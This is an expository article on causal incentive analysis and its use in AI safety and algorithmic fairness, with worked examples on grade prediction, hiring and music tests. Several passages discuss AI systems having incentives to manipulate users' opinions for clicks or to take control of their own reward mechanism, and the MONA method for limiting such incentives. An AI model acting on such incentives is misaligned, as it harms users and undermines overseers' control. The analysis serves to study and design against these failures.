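# What Uses in Fairness and Mechanism Design Show About the Value of Causal Incentive Analysis for AI Safety

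## What is causal incentive analysis, and what can it prove?

Causal incentive analysis is a set of tools for working out, before anyone builds an AI system, what an optimal agent would respond to and what it would have reason to influence. An analyst draws a diagram of causes and effects that contains the agent's decision, the information it has, the goal it maximises and the parts of the world in between. The analyst applies a few rules about the diagram's arrows to determine which variables could matter to the agent.

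Causal incentive analysis doesn't require knowledge of the agent's internal workings. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that the system is smart enough to do what helps it attain its goals. For example, a chess program often has an incentive to capture its opponent's queen, whatever code produces its moves. The analysis therefore applies to training methods as much as to finished models, a distinction made in the tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023). A developer can compare two training objectives on paper and discard the one that rewards manipulating users. However, the proofs cover only the optimal agent in the diagram, and a trained system may fall short of it.

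### Origins

The diagrams come from decision analysis, the study of how people should choose under uncertainty. Ronald Howard wrote about the value of information in 1966, and in 1984 he and James Matheson described influence diagrams, which show a choice, the uncertain facts around it and the payoff in one picture. The theory of causation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In his graphs, an arrow from X to Y means that an outside change to X can change Y, but an outside change to Y does not change X.

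*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, a 2019 paper by Tom Everitt, Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Shane Legg at DeepMind, joined the two by requiring every arrow in an influence diagram to stand for a causal relation. Earlier researchers had found graphical tests for useless observations, mainly so that a computer could delete them and find the best policy faster. The 2019 paper used such tests to find out what an agent would benefit from knowing or controlling. Its abstract gives one example from fairness (a classifier for job applications that should not use the candidate's ethnicity) and one from safety (an agent that should not take control of its own reward mechanism), so the approach was meant for both uses from the start.

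*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), presented two years later at AAAI, a leading AI conference, is the standard statement of the theory. It defines four incentive concepts and proves a graphical test for each. The University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported that Everitt and Ryan Carey, one of its researchers, had founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020. The group describes its purpose as designing "safe and fair AI algorithms", and lists the 2019 and 2020 papers as superseded by the 2021 one.

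Researchers still use the diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

### From causal model to optimal policy

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that determines its value from its direct causes and its own random input. The random inputs are independent of one another and represent whatever the model leaves out. Given their values, the functions determine the value of every variable.

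An analyst can use a structural causal model to compute answers to "what if" questions. To intervene on a variable X, written do(X = x), the analyst replaces the function for X with the constant x and recalculates everything downstream. To answer a counterfactual question, the analyst does the same while keeping the random inputs from the case that actually occurred. Y(x) is the value Y would take if X were set to x.

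An arrow in a causal diagram points from a cause to its effect. Influence travels only in that direction, but observing either one can provide information about the other. For example, the weather causes a barometer's reading, and the reading causes the forecast. Moving the barometer's needle by hand would change the forecast but not the weather, even though seeing the needle fall tells an observer something about the weather.

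A causal influence diagram adds an agent to the picture. It is a graph without cycles whose nodes come in three kinds:

- chance nodes, for features of the environment;
- decision nodes, for the agent's choices;
- utility nodes, for the quantities whose sum the agent maximises.

An arrow from a variable into a decision node means the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses. In the umbrella diagram, arrows run from the barometer and the forecast into the decision, and from the decision and the weather into the utility.

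The decision node has no function until the analyst supplies a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to a choice, perhaps with some randomness. With a policy in place, the diagram and its functions form an ordinary structural causal model, in which questions about interventions and counterfactuals have definite answers. A policy is optimal if no other policy in the model has higher expected utility. There may be several optimal policies, which matters for the definitions below.

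### Requisite observations

Suppose it rains on 40 per cent of days. The barometer reads low on 90 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry ones, and the forecast reports the reading correctly nine times in ten. Carrying an umbrella lowers utility by 2 units, and getting caught in the rain without one lowers it by 10. The best rule is to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20 per cent.

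| What the agent sees | Best expected utility |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.00 |
| Forecast only | −1.69 |
| Barometer only | −1.36 |
| Barometer and forecast | −1.36 |

The forecast is useful to an agent who cannot see the barometer. An agent who can see it gains nothing from the forecast, whatever the probabilities and utilities, because all the forecast's information about the weather came through the barometer. We can prove this from the arrows alone, using a rule called d-separation.

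Pearl's rule determines whether information can flow along a path between two variables, whatever the direction of its arrows, when an observer knows certain other variables. In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), information flows between A and C unless the observer knows B, which blocks the path. A collider (A → B ← C) blocks the path unless the observer knows B or something that B causes. For example, a burglar and a small earthquake can both set off an alarm. Normally neither tells you anything about the other, but if you know that the alarm rang, learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. When a set of known variables blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are then independent, given that set, in every model with that graph.

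An observation is requisite when the decision and the other observations do not d-separate it from the utilities that the decision can affect. The forecast is nonrequisite because every path from it to the utility is blocked. One path runs through the barometer and then the weather, and the barometer blocks it because the agent knows the reading. The other paths run through the decision, and either the decision or the barometer blocks each of them. The barometer is requisite because it connects to the utility through the weather, which the agent does not see, leaving that path open.

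Everitt and colleagues built their 2019 paper around a diagram of the same shape. In it, a system uses a user's step count to recommend how many calories the user should eat. The system also receives an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count. Of these two inputs, only the step count is requisite.

The reduced graph is the diagram that remains after deleting the arrows from nonrequisite observations into the decision. An optimal agent does just as well without those observations, and two of the four tests in *Agent Incentives* use the reduced graph.

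### The four incentive concepts

Each concept is defined in terms of optimal policies and has a separate test that uses only the arrows. In these tests, a directed path is one that follows the arrows forwards all the way.

| Concept | Meaning for a variable X | The graph admits it exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Seeing X before deciding raises the best attainable expected utility | Given the decision and the other observations, an open path links X to a utility that the decision can affect |
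| Response incentive | Every optimal policy changes its decision in some case where X changes | The reduced graph has a directed path from X to the decision |
| Value of control | Free choice of how X behaves would raise the best attainable expected utility | The reduced graph has a directed path from X to a utility |
| Instrumental control incentive | The decision can affect utility by way of X | The graph has a directed path from the decision, through X, to a utility |

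The value of information of X is the best expected utility the agent can get with an arrow from X to the decision, minus the best it can get without one. In the umbrella example, the barometer is worth 0.33 to an agent that already sees the forecast, while the forecast is worth zero to an agent that already sees the barometer. The measure applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, since an agent cannot observe the outcome of a choice before making it. A variable can have value of information even if the agent cannot see it. The weather does, although no arrow runs from it to the decision and the agent has to infer it from the barometer. The 2019 paper points out that where the diagram only approximates reality, an agent might find a way to observe such a variable directly, like a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

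There is a response incentive on a variable X if every optimal policy makes the decision depend causally on X. Formally, for every optimal policy, some intervention do(X = x) must change the decision for some setting of the random inputs. The policy stays fixed during the intervention. Changing the weather changes the barometer, which changes the choice, so both carry a response incentive. The forecast does not, because some optimal policies ignore it, even if others might use it to break a tie. A variable can also have value of information without a response incentive. For example, seeing a neighbour's wet coat that is out of sight might help the agent choose, but soaking the coat with a hose would not change the decision.

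Developers want a system to respond to some things, such as an instruction to switch off, but not to others, such as a job applicant's gender. The second case connects response incentives to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision about a person would be the same if their sensitive attribute had been different.

Decision analysts earlier described value of control as what a decision maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" to control an uncertain variable. The wizard may replace the function for X with any other function of the same causes. The umbrella carrier would pay to control the weather. They would also pay to make the barometer more accurate, since a better reading leads to a better choice, but would pay nothing to improve a forecast they don't need to read.

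The fourth concept, the instrumental control incentive, covers only what an agent can influence with the decision it actually has. Neither the weather nor the barometer carries this incentive, because carrying an umbrella affects neither of them. The formal definition uses a nested counterfactual. X(d) is the value X would take if the agent made some alternative decision d, and U(X(d)) is the utility that would result if X took that value while the agent's actual decision stayed in force everywhere else. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation and some alternative d for which the expected value of U(X(d)) differs from the expected value of U. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it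 through every other route. The incentive is present if changing the first copy changes utility.

The concepts of response incentive and instrumental control incentive exist because the 2019 definitions covered too much. As Carey and colleagues pointed out, a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it, and a pilot would benefit from knowing the altitude even if the altimeter were permanently broken. Value of control and value of information count such cases. They describe what would help an agent if it had powers it lacks, so they are a poor guide to what it will do. They are still useful to someone worried that the diagram understates the agent's powers.

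### Posts, opinions and clicks

A content recommender shows why safety researchers wanted the fourth concept. The system chooses which posts to show a user, with the goal of maximising clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on. A directed path runs from the decision, through opinions, to the utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had described this worry about social media in words, saying that a system that learns to maximise clicks may change people to make them more predictable. Carey and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user, for instance, could be easier to predict and so yield a higher click rate.

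Suppose a calm post earns 5 clicks and an inflammatory post earns 4, but the inflammatory post also agitates the user, which brings 3 more clicks. The optimal system shows the inflammatory post and gets 7 clicks. If it showed the same post but the user had the opinions they would have had after the calm one, the total would fall to 4. The other 3 clicks add to the system's utility through the user's opinions, so the incentive is present under the definition.

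The proposed remedy changes the objective. Designers reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the opinions the user held before the system showed any posts. Posts still influence opinions, but no arrow now runs from the influenced opinions to the utility, so the system no longer has an incentive to change them. In the example, the model predicts 5 clicks for the calm post and 4 for the inflammatory one, so the optimal system switches to the calm post.

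The remedy removes the system's reason to change opinions. The system may still change them as a side effect, since the graph still has an arrow from posts to opinions. Carey's later work uses a separate term, "impact incentive", for influence on a variable whether or not the agent gains by it.

The remedy also depends on how the click model is built. If it is trained on data from users whom earlier posts had already agitated, its predictions might include the extra clicks from agitation, and the system would again have an incentive to agitate users. Carey and colleagues propose using either a model that treats posts as independent or one trained on users who each saw only one post. They also warn more generally about proxies, since the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if an incentive on another leads to the same decisions. For example, a recommender with no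 incentive to shift users' opinions might still have an incentive to shift their mood.

### What a graph can prove

A graph specifies which variables can affect which, but not how strongly or in what way, so many different sets of functions and probabilities fit the same graph. A graph admits an incentive if at least one of these sets produces it. In the recommender example, if opinions had no effect on clicks, so that agitation brought 0 extra clicks instead of 3, the graph could stay the same but there would be no incentive.

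*Agent Incentives* proves that each of the four tests is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the test finds no suitable path, no set of numbers fitting the graph produces the incentive. Completeness means that if the test finds a suitable path, at least one set of numbers fitting the graph produces the incentive.

To prove soundness for instrumental control, suppose that no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. Then either the decision cannot affect X, so X(d) equals X, or X cannot affect utility. Either way, U(X(d)) equals U. To prove completeness, suppose that such a path exists. Let every variable be 0 or 1, let each variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the optimal agent chooses 1. If X instead behaved as though the agent had chosen 0, utility would drop to 0, so the incentive is present.

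A negative result is more useful to a system designer than a positive one. If the graph is right, a negative result guarantees that there is no incentive, whatever the numbers in the model. A positive result shows only that an incentive is possible, and the model that proves it may be artificial, such as a row of variables that copy one another. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) therefore describes the tests as a way to rule incentives out. On this reading, completeness means that no other test using only the same graph could rule out more.

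*MONA* (2025) uses the test for instrumental control in a proof about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward over many steps. The paper proposes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, which trains the agent to maximise only the current step's reward plus an overseer's approval of the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a directed path runs from each action through the states that follow it to every later reward, so the graph admits a control incentive on all of those states and rewards. Under the proposed method, the test finds an incentive only on the current step's state, reward and approval. *MONA* states its theorem as a claim about which incentives each agent has, but where the theorem says an incentive is present, the lemma behind it shows only that the graph admits one. The test fully supports the claim that matters for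 safety, which is that an agent trained with the proposed method has no control incentive on later states or rewards.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their tests can overestimate incentives, because a graph can admit an incentive that isn't present. The statistician Christopher Meek had shown that when d-separation fails to hold between two variables, almost every probability distribution fitting the graph makes them dependent. Everitt and colleagues thought this result could probably be extended to incentives, which would make overestimates rare. The umbrella example gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose the barometer reads low on 60 per cent of rainy days and 50 per cent of dry ones. The chance of rain is then 44 per cent after a low reading and 35 per cent after a high one. Both exceed 20 per cent, so the agent carries the umbrella either way, and the barometer has no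 value even though it is still requisite. Small changes to the numbers don't alter this, so the case is not a rare exception. When an agent chooses among a few options, weak information often doesn't change its choice.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

*Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the analysis does not measure how strong an incentive is. It only tests whether one is present. If agitation in the recommender example added half a click instead of 3, the optimal system would show the calm post, which earns 5 clicks against 4.5, and would manipulate nobody. The instrumental control incentive would still be present by the formal definition, because agitating the user by some other means would raise the total to 5.5. A designer who looked only at the graph could not tell this harmless case from the earlier one, in which manipulation was the best policy.

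The analyst must also know the causal graph. The 2019 paper treats this requirement as tolerable because people often know or can guess the rough structure of an interaction even when they have no hope of knowing the probabilities, and because the tests are quick enough to repeat on several candidate graphs. Repeating the tests helps when the analyst is unsure about arrows they have thought of, but it can't account for an arrow nobody considered, and one missing arrow can overturn a guarantee of no incentive. Everitt and colleagues argue that most kinds of incentive are impossible to infer without a causal model of the agent's environment, so the analyst probably cannot avoid making causal assumptions.

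Diagrams are also hard to use when causal relations change, because a diagram has one fixed set of arrows, while an early event can determine which later influences exist. For example, if a user of the recommender switched to a feed in date order, the system's choice of posts would no longer affect what the user reads. Decision trees, which draw a separate branch for each course of events, handle this better, as the 2019 paper noted, but they are much larger.

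All four tests are for diagrams with a single decision. An analyst can extend them to longer interactions by treating an agent's whole plan as one large decision, or by treating every other decision as a fixed rule. Everitt, Fox and colleagues find drawbacks in both. Combining the decisions works only when there is a single agent, and it obscures which decision an incentive belongs to. Holding the other decisions fixed leaves out how people and programs adapt. For example, an opponent who knows that you have gained information may play more cautiously, which can leave you worse off than if you hadn't gained it.

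The single-decision test can mislead when applied to an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. One component, the actor, chooses actions and receives scores from another, the critic, which learns to predict reward. In the diagram, the actor's utility is the critic's score, and no directed path runs from the actor's action through the state of the world to that score, so the test finds no instrumental control incentive on the state. But the actor still behaves as though it were trying to control the state, because the critic has learned to give high scores to actions that lead to reward. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) notes that an ordinary influence diagram cannot represent such interaction between decision-makers. The working group addressed this limitation with causal games, which give each of several agents its own decisions and utilities.

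## What did the tools find when applied to algorithmic fairness?

Counterfactual fairness is older than causal incentive analysis. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as a standard for predictions about people, under which a prediction should be the same as it would have been if the person's race or gender were different. Causal incentive analysis adds the question of whether the best available model will violate this standard if a developer trains only for accuracy.

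### Predicting grades

*Agent Incentives* uses the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. The model receives each applicant's gender and high school, but not their race. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their university grade. Gender affects none of these. The model's utility is the accuracy of its prediction.

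High school is a requisite observation because it helps to predict the grade. Gender is nonrequisite, so the reduced graph omits its arrow into the prediction. A directed path still runs from race through high school to the prediction, but none runs from gender, so a response incentive is possible on race but not on gender.

A theorem in the paper connects this result to fairness. In a model with one decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on that attribute. Formally, a policy is counterfactually fair if

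Pr(D(a′) = d | o, a) = Pr(D = d | o, a)

for every decision d, every possible set of observations o and every pair of attribute values a and a′. Here a is the person's actual attribute, and D(a′) is the decision the same policy would have made about them if the attribute had been a′.

Half of the proof is immediate, because without a response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes, and such a policy is counterfactually fair. The other half must also cover policies that choose at random, whose decision in a single case might change even though the probabilities stay the same. A counterfactually fair policy picks from the same set of options whatever the person's attribute. If it is optimal, then always picking one fixed option from that set is also optimal, and a policy that does this never responds to the attribute. So if any optimal policy is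 fair, there is no response incentive.

Under an earlier graphical condition from Kusner and colleagues, a prediction can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if that attribute directly or indirectly causes it. Race and gender both meet this condition here, since the model receives gender as an input. The test for response incentives distinguishes them, because a model could discriminate by gender but would not become more accurate by doing so, whereas the most accurate model may have to treat applicants differently by race unless every school teaches equally well.

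The paper's remedy is to stop giving the model the applicant's high school. No path then leads from race to the prediction, so there can be no response incentive. However, the only remaining input is gender, which carries no information about grades in this diagram, so the most accurate model now predicts the same grade for everyone. The remedy prevents discrimination but loses the accuracy the university also wanted. A real model would have other inputs, but the same tradeoff arises for each one that race affects.

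In the same example, race has no value of information while the model sees the high school. Knowing race would not help the model, because the school already provides everything race could reveal about the grade. Yet the incentive to be unfair is present. Removing the school from the model's inputs removes that incentive but gives race value of information. A developer who later added an input that happened to correlate with race, such as a postcode, could bring the discrimination back. *Agent Incentives* recommends checking value of information to catch such problems early.

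### Unfair predictions from fair labels

Everitt, Carey and their co-authors thought the approach would work for any definition of fairness, by checking whether every optimal policy violates it. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) did this for gaps between groups. Carolyn Ashurst, who worked at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote it with Carey, Everitt and others, including Silvia Chiappa, a DeepMind researcher who had already published on causal fairness. They wanted to know how a model could be less fair than the labels (the correct answers in its training data) it learned from.

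They begin with total variation, the difference between two groups' averages. For a variable V and a sensitive attribute A with a baseline group a₀ and a marginalised group a₁,

ATV(V) = E(V | A = a₁) − E(V | A = a₀).

Introduced total variation compares the size of this gap in the model's predictions Ŷ with its size in the labels Y:

ITV = |ATV(Ŷ)| − |ATV(Y)|.

A positive value means that the model has widened the gap. Computer vision researchers had already been measuring something similar, called bias amplification. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) traces the term to work by Zhao and colleagues on recognising situations in images. Ashurst and colleagues' contribution was to treat the predictor as an agent. The prediction is a decision node, the input features are its observations, and the agent's utility is the negative of the loss, the penalty for errors that training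 minimises. This let them reuse the results about requisite observations and value of information.

In the first example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test. Its only input is whether each applicant has a degree in maths or statistics. Among men, 80 per cent studied maths and 20 per cent statistics, and among women the shares are reversed. Mathematicians pass the test 51 per cent of the time and statisticians 49 per cent. Men therefore pass at a rate of 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.506 and women at 0.494, a gap of 0.012.

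If training uses squared error, the optimal model predicts 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians. The gap between men's and women's average predictions is then also 0.012, so introduced total variation is zero. Zero-one loss counts each prediction only as right or wrong. With the same data and features, the optimal model under this loss predicts that every mathematician passes and every statistician fails. It therefore predicts a pass for 80 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, which increases the gap to 0.6 and introduced total variation to 0.588.

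The new measure is related to two established fairness criteria, separation and sufficiency. A predictor satisfies separation if, among people with the same true label, the prediction is independent of the sensitive attribute. It satisfies sufficiency if, among people with the same prediction, the true label is independent of the attribute. Ashurst and colleagues prove that separation rules out introduced total variation when labels are binary, and that sufficiency rules out a reduction in the gap when predictions are binary. The converse of the first result fails, since the squared-error model in the hiring example violates separation but leaves the gap unchanged.

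They also prove an exact relation using mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another:

I(Ŷ; A) − I(Y; A) = I(Ŷ; A | Y) − I(Y; A | Ŷ).

The information the predictions carry about the attribute, minus the information the labels carry about it, equals the extent to which the model violates separation minus the extent to which it violates sufficiency.

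### When accuracy widens the gap

Under the general criterion, which applies to any loss function, a graph admits an incentive for introduced total variation, under which every optimal predictor widens the gap, exactly when at least one requisite feature is d-connected to the sensitive attribute. If no useful feature is statistically related to gender, an optimal model that uses only useful features gives men and women the same average prediction, so its gap is zero and cannot exceed the gap in the labels. Conversely, for every graph that meets the criterion, Ashurst and colleagues construct numbers that produce the incentive. In one construction, an extreme version of the hiring test, the feature is a copy of the attribute.

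The researchers acknowledge that most realistic graphs meet this criterion, since it takes only one useful feature that correlates with gender or race. The criterion therefore rarely rules out that a system widens the gap, and meeting it does not show that a system does. In the researchers' simulation of random models that met the criterion, about a fifth widened the gap noticeably.

A narrower criterion covers P-admissible losses, those for which the best prediction is the average label among people with the same features. Squared error and cross-entropy, two of the most common losses in machine learning, are P-admissible, but zero-one loss is not. Under a P-admissible loss, an optimal model can widen the gap only if two further conditions hold: the model does not receive the sensitive attribute as a feature, and the attribute is still d-connected to the loss given the model's features.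 These are the graphical conditions for value of information, meaning that knowing the attribute could help the model predict better.

The model's prediction for each woman is the average label of everyone who shares her features. If women with any given features have the same average label as everyone with those features, then the average prediction for women equals women's average label. The same holds for men, so the model reproduces the gap in the labels. The condition is met if gender reveals nothing more about the label once the features are known, as in the hiring example, where the degree blocks every path from gender to the test result. It is also met if gender is itself a feature, because everyone who shares a woman's features is then a woman.

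Giving the predictor the sensitive attribute therefore always removes the incentive to introduce total variation under a P-admissible loss. This conflicts with a common intuition, often called fairness through unawareness, that a model cannot discriminate by an attribute it never sees. Chiappa and William Isaac made the same observation in 2019 for models in which all relationships are linear, and the new result extends it to nonlinear relationships.

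### The music test

Ashurst and colleagues illustrate the corollary with a music course. A model predicts whether a student will pass the final test, using only the result of an initial test that is biased against women. Half the students of each gender have high aptitude. High-aptitude students pass the final test 95 per cent of the time and low-aptitude students 5 per cent, whatever their gender. All high-aptitude men pass the initial test, but only 90 per cent of high-aptitude women do. Low-aptitude students of either gender pass it 5 per cent of the time.

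The labels in this example are perfectly fair, since half of the men and half of the women pass the final test. The optimal predictions under squared error follow from the probabilities:

| Result of the initial test | Gender withheld | Gender supplied: men | Gender supplied: women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.903 |
| Failed | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.136 |

Without gender as an input, the model makes the same prediction for everyone who failed the initial test, even though a man who failed certainly has low aptitude and a woman who failed has almost a one in ten chance of high aptitude. Since 52.5 per cent of men and only 47.5 per cent of women pass the initial test, the average prediction is 0.520 for men and 0.480 for women. The model has introduced a gap of about 0.04 that was not in the labels. When gender is an input, the model can correct for the bias in the initial test,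 and both averages are exactly 0.5.

The correction lowers the prediction for women who passed the initial test from 0.905 to 0.903, and Ashurst and colleagues accept that those with high aptitude may find this unfair. The corrected model also isn't counterfactually fair. A man and a woman who both failed the initial test receive different predictions because of their gender, and the optimal model has a response incentive on gender.

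The two papers can therefore lead to opposite recommendations. The university removes a response incentive on race by withholding an input that race affects, while the music school removes introduced total variation by supplying gender itself as an input. The remedies differ because one definition of fairness compares a person with their counterfactual self and the other compares group averages. A diagram can show which remedy suits which definition, but someone has to choose the definition first.

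The corollary also has a large practical limitation. If the music school must accept or reject each student and uses a cut-off of 0.5, it accepts everyone who passed the initial test and rejects everyone who failed it, whether or not the model knows gender. The acceptance rates are then 52.5 per cent for men and 47.5 per cent for women, so the gap returns, slightly larger than before. A cut-off has the same effect as training with zero-one loss. Ashurst and colleagues point out that the school could avoid this by accepting each student with a probability equal to their prediction. They also note that some decisions, such as the size of an insurance payout, need no cut-off. But hiring, admissions and bail usually require a yes or a no, and few institutions would want to make these decisions at random.

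Trained image-recognition models provide evidence that cut-offs matter this much. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) recalculated an earlier measure of bias amplification after changing only the cut-off at which a model's scores counted as a positive prediction. The measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

### Fair and unfair paths

Group averages can't show what caused a gap between groups. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where men were 14 per cent more likely to be admitted than women. Gender might have affected admission directly, or through the applicant's choice of department. Many people consider the direct effect discriminatory but the effect through department choice acceptable, at least on the university's part.

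A path-specific effect is the part of a causal effect that travels along chosen paths. The concept comes from Pearl and also underlies the path-specific objectives of later safety work. To compute the effect, the analyst changes the attribute from a₀ to a₁ along the chosen paths, keeps it at a₀ along all others, and calculates the resulting change in the expected outcome. Ashurst and colleagues define the path-specific introduced effect as the size of this effect on the model's prediction minus the size of the corresponding effect on the label.

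In the paper's example, a model scores job applicants' résumés by imitating human reviewers, and its only input is whether the applicant's degree is in maths or statistics. Reviewers award 5 points for either degree, then unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80 per cent of the mathematicians and women 80 per cent of the statisticians. Under squared error, the optimal model gives each degree the average score reviewers give its holders, which is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics.

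With equal numbers of men and women, changing an applicant from a man to a woman along the path through degree lowers the chance of a maths degree from 80 to 20 per cent, so the expected prediction falls by 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. The same change has no effect on the reviewers' scores along this path, because the reviewers value both degrees equally. The introduced effect is therefore 0.72. The model predicts lower scores for statistics graduates because most of them are women.

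Total variation would not reveal this. The reviewers' scores differ by 2 points between men and women, and the model's differ by only 0.72, so introduced total variation is −1.28. An auditor who looked only at the group gap would conclude that the model had improved on the reviewers. An auditor who considered degree a reasonable basis for hiring, and so approved the path through it, might also clear the model. The problem can arise even if the reviewers aren't prejudiced. If men scored higher because more of them had coding experience, which the job required, the model would still penalise statistics degrees.

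In 2017, Kilbertus and colleagues defined proxy discrimination as a sensitive attribute influencing a decision through a proxy. A person's name, for example, may be a proxy for gender. They did not explain how to tell whether a variable is a proxy. Ashurst and colleagues suggest checking whether the sensitive attribute's effect through that variable is larger on the prediction than on the label, as it is for degree here.

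The example also leads to their warning about a common way of making models fair, training them under a constraint that suppresses effects along unfair paths. Suppose the résumé model also receives gender. It can then copy the reviewers exactly, giving men 6 and women 4 whatever their degree, so all the discrimination is along the direct path from gender to the score. Suppose a developer then forbids any direct effect of gender and retrains the model. The most accurate scores it can now give are 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics. This removes the direct effect but creates an effect of 0.72 along the path through degree, which the developer left unconstrained because they considered it fair.

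A developer could instead train the model with gender and correct for it afterwards. Scoring every applicant as a man would give everyone 6 points in this example, regardless of degree. Ashurst and colleagues caution that methods which fit the causal model first, without such constraints, might still carry some risk.

The graphical criterion for path-specific introduced effects is about as easy to meet as the general one for total variation. It requires that one of the chosen paths lead from the attribute to a requisite feature and then to the prediction. Path-specific effects are harder to measure than introduced total variation, which requires only data on the attribute, labels and predictions. Measuring a path-specific effect usually requires the causal graph and sometimes the exact functions behind it.

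### What the decision node added

Causal fairness research had not used decision and utility nodes, and much of it still doesn't. In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim add the predictor to a structural causal model as one more mechanism, which the designer controls. They show that forcing the gap between groups to zero during training almost never corrects the underlying causal effects. Their alternative starts from "business necessity", the legal idea that an employer may use a factor that correlates with race or gender if the job requires it. If a path falls under business necessity, its effect on the prediction must equal its effect on the true outcome. This is close to requiring the path-specific introduced effect to be zero, and it needs no utility node.

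*Mind the Gap* (2024), by the same two researchers, Plečko and Bareinboim, comes even closer to the hiring test. It describes a company that has hired 49 per cent of female applicants and 51 per cent of male ones. A model trained on these records, with a hiring threshold of one half, rejects every woman and hires every man, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100. The 2024 preprint cites neither *Agent Incentives* nor Ashurst and colleagues.

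To analyse such cases, Plečko and Bareinboim define the margin complement, the amount by which the cut-off moves a person's score. A woman whose score is rounded down from 0.49 to 0 has a margin complement of −0.49, and a man whose score is rounded up from 0.51 to 1 has one of +0.49. For each type of causal path, they split the final gap into the part inherited from the true outcome and the part the cut-off adds.

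They also prove that, under their causal assumptions, the sensitive attribute affects the score that minimizes squared error as it affects the true outcome, along every type of path, provided the model sees the attribute along with the other variables. This extends the lesson of the music test from group averages to individual paths. It also bears on when P-admissible losses prevent path-specific introduced effects, a question Ashurst and colleagues left open. In the résumé example, a model that saw gender would show no effect of gender through degree, but it would fully reproduce the reviewers' direct discrimination.

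Plečko and Bareinboim found the amplification and its link to the loss function without a utility node, so neither discovery required one. Their method also measures the size of each effect, which no graphical test can do. They applied it to COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. Race had no statistically significant direct effect on whether people reoffended, but it did have a statistically significant direct effect on the COMPAS score.

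The decision and utility nodes are more useful when an auditor has no access to a company's model or the model does not exist yet. A rough causal graph can still rule out an incentive in these cases, though confirming one requires data, as Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge. The nodes also distinguish unfairness that a model could show from unfairness that training for accuracy would reward, which Kusner's condition does not do. Making this distinction requires assuming that the trained model is optimal.

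### Uptake by fairness researchers

The clearest case of outside researchers building on the tools is *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023), by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters. They argue that researchers should judge the goal a system pursues instead of constraining its decisions, and define a fair goal in terms of value of information.

Under their definition, the analyst names some essential features, which are a legitimate basis for the decision even if they correlate strongly with the sensitive attribute. A utility function is fair if someone who already knows the essential features would gain nothing by also learning the attribute. Their graphical test for this condition follows from the value-of-information theorem in *Agent Incentives*, and they cite Ashurst and colleagues as evidence that the concept is useful for fairness.

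One example shows how a utility node can reveal unfairness that counterfactual fairness misses. An employer wants to hire people who will satisfy the most customers, which depends on the quality of their work and the hours they put in. The sensitive attribute is whether an applicant will later take parental leave. Future leave cannot affect the application, so every policy that relies only on the application is counterfactually fair with respect to leave, even a policy of rejecting applicants who seem likely to take leave based on their age and gender. Under the new definition, the employer's goal is unfair, because an employer who already knew how good each applicant's work would be could still do better by learning who would take leave. The proposed remedy is to adjust the goal so that hours lost to leave don't count against anyone.

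Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated admissions to a mathematics department with 100,000 applicants and 50,000 places. The original goal was to maximise the number of graduates. Adjusting this goal to be fair, with entrance test score as the essential feature, raised the number of minority students admitted from 11,057 to 13,114. The total number of graduates fell by 97, from 25,670 to 25,573.

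Another argument against counterfactual fairness uses the example of a college that sees applicants' school grades. The grades are biased by group and also contain random errors that differ between the groups. Any counterfactually fair policy must then ignore grades and treat all applicants alike. Other researchers had already shown that, under weak conditions, a counterfactually fair policy can't depend on anything the sensitive attribute affects. The university in the grade-prediction example had the same problem when it gave up its only useful input.

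A weakness of their own definition is that someone must choose which features are essential, and that is an ethical judgement that can't be derived from a diagram. They also concede that a fair goal can produce an unfair decision when information is poor. For example, if an employer needs physically strong workers but knows only applicants' hair length, the best policy under a fair goal is to guess strength from hair length.

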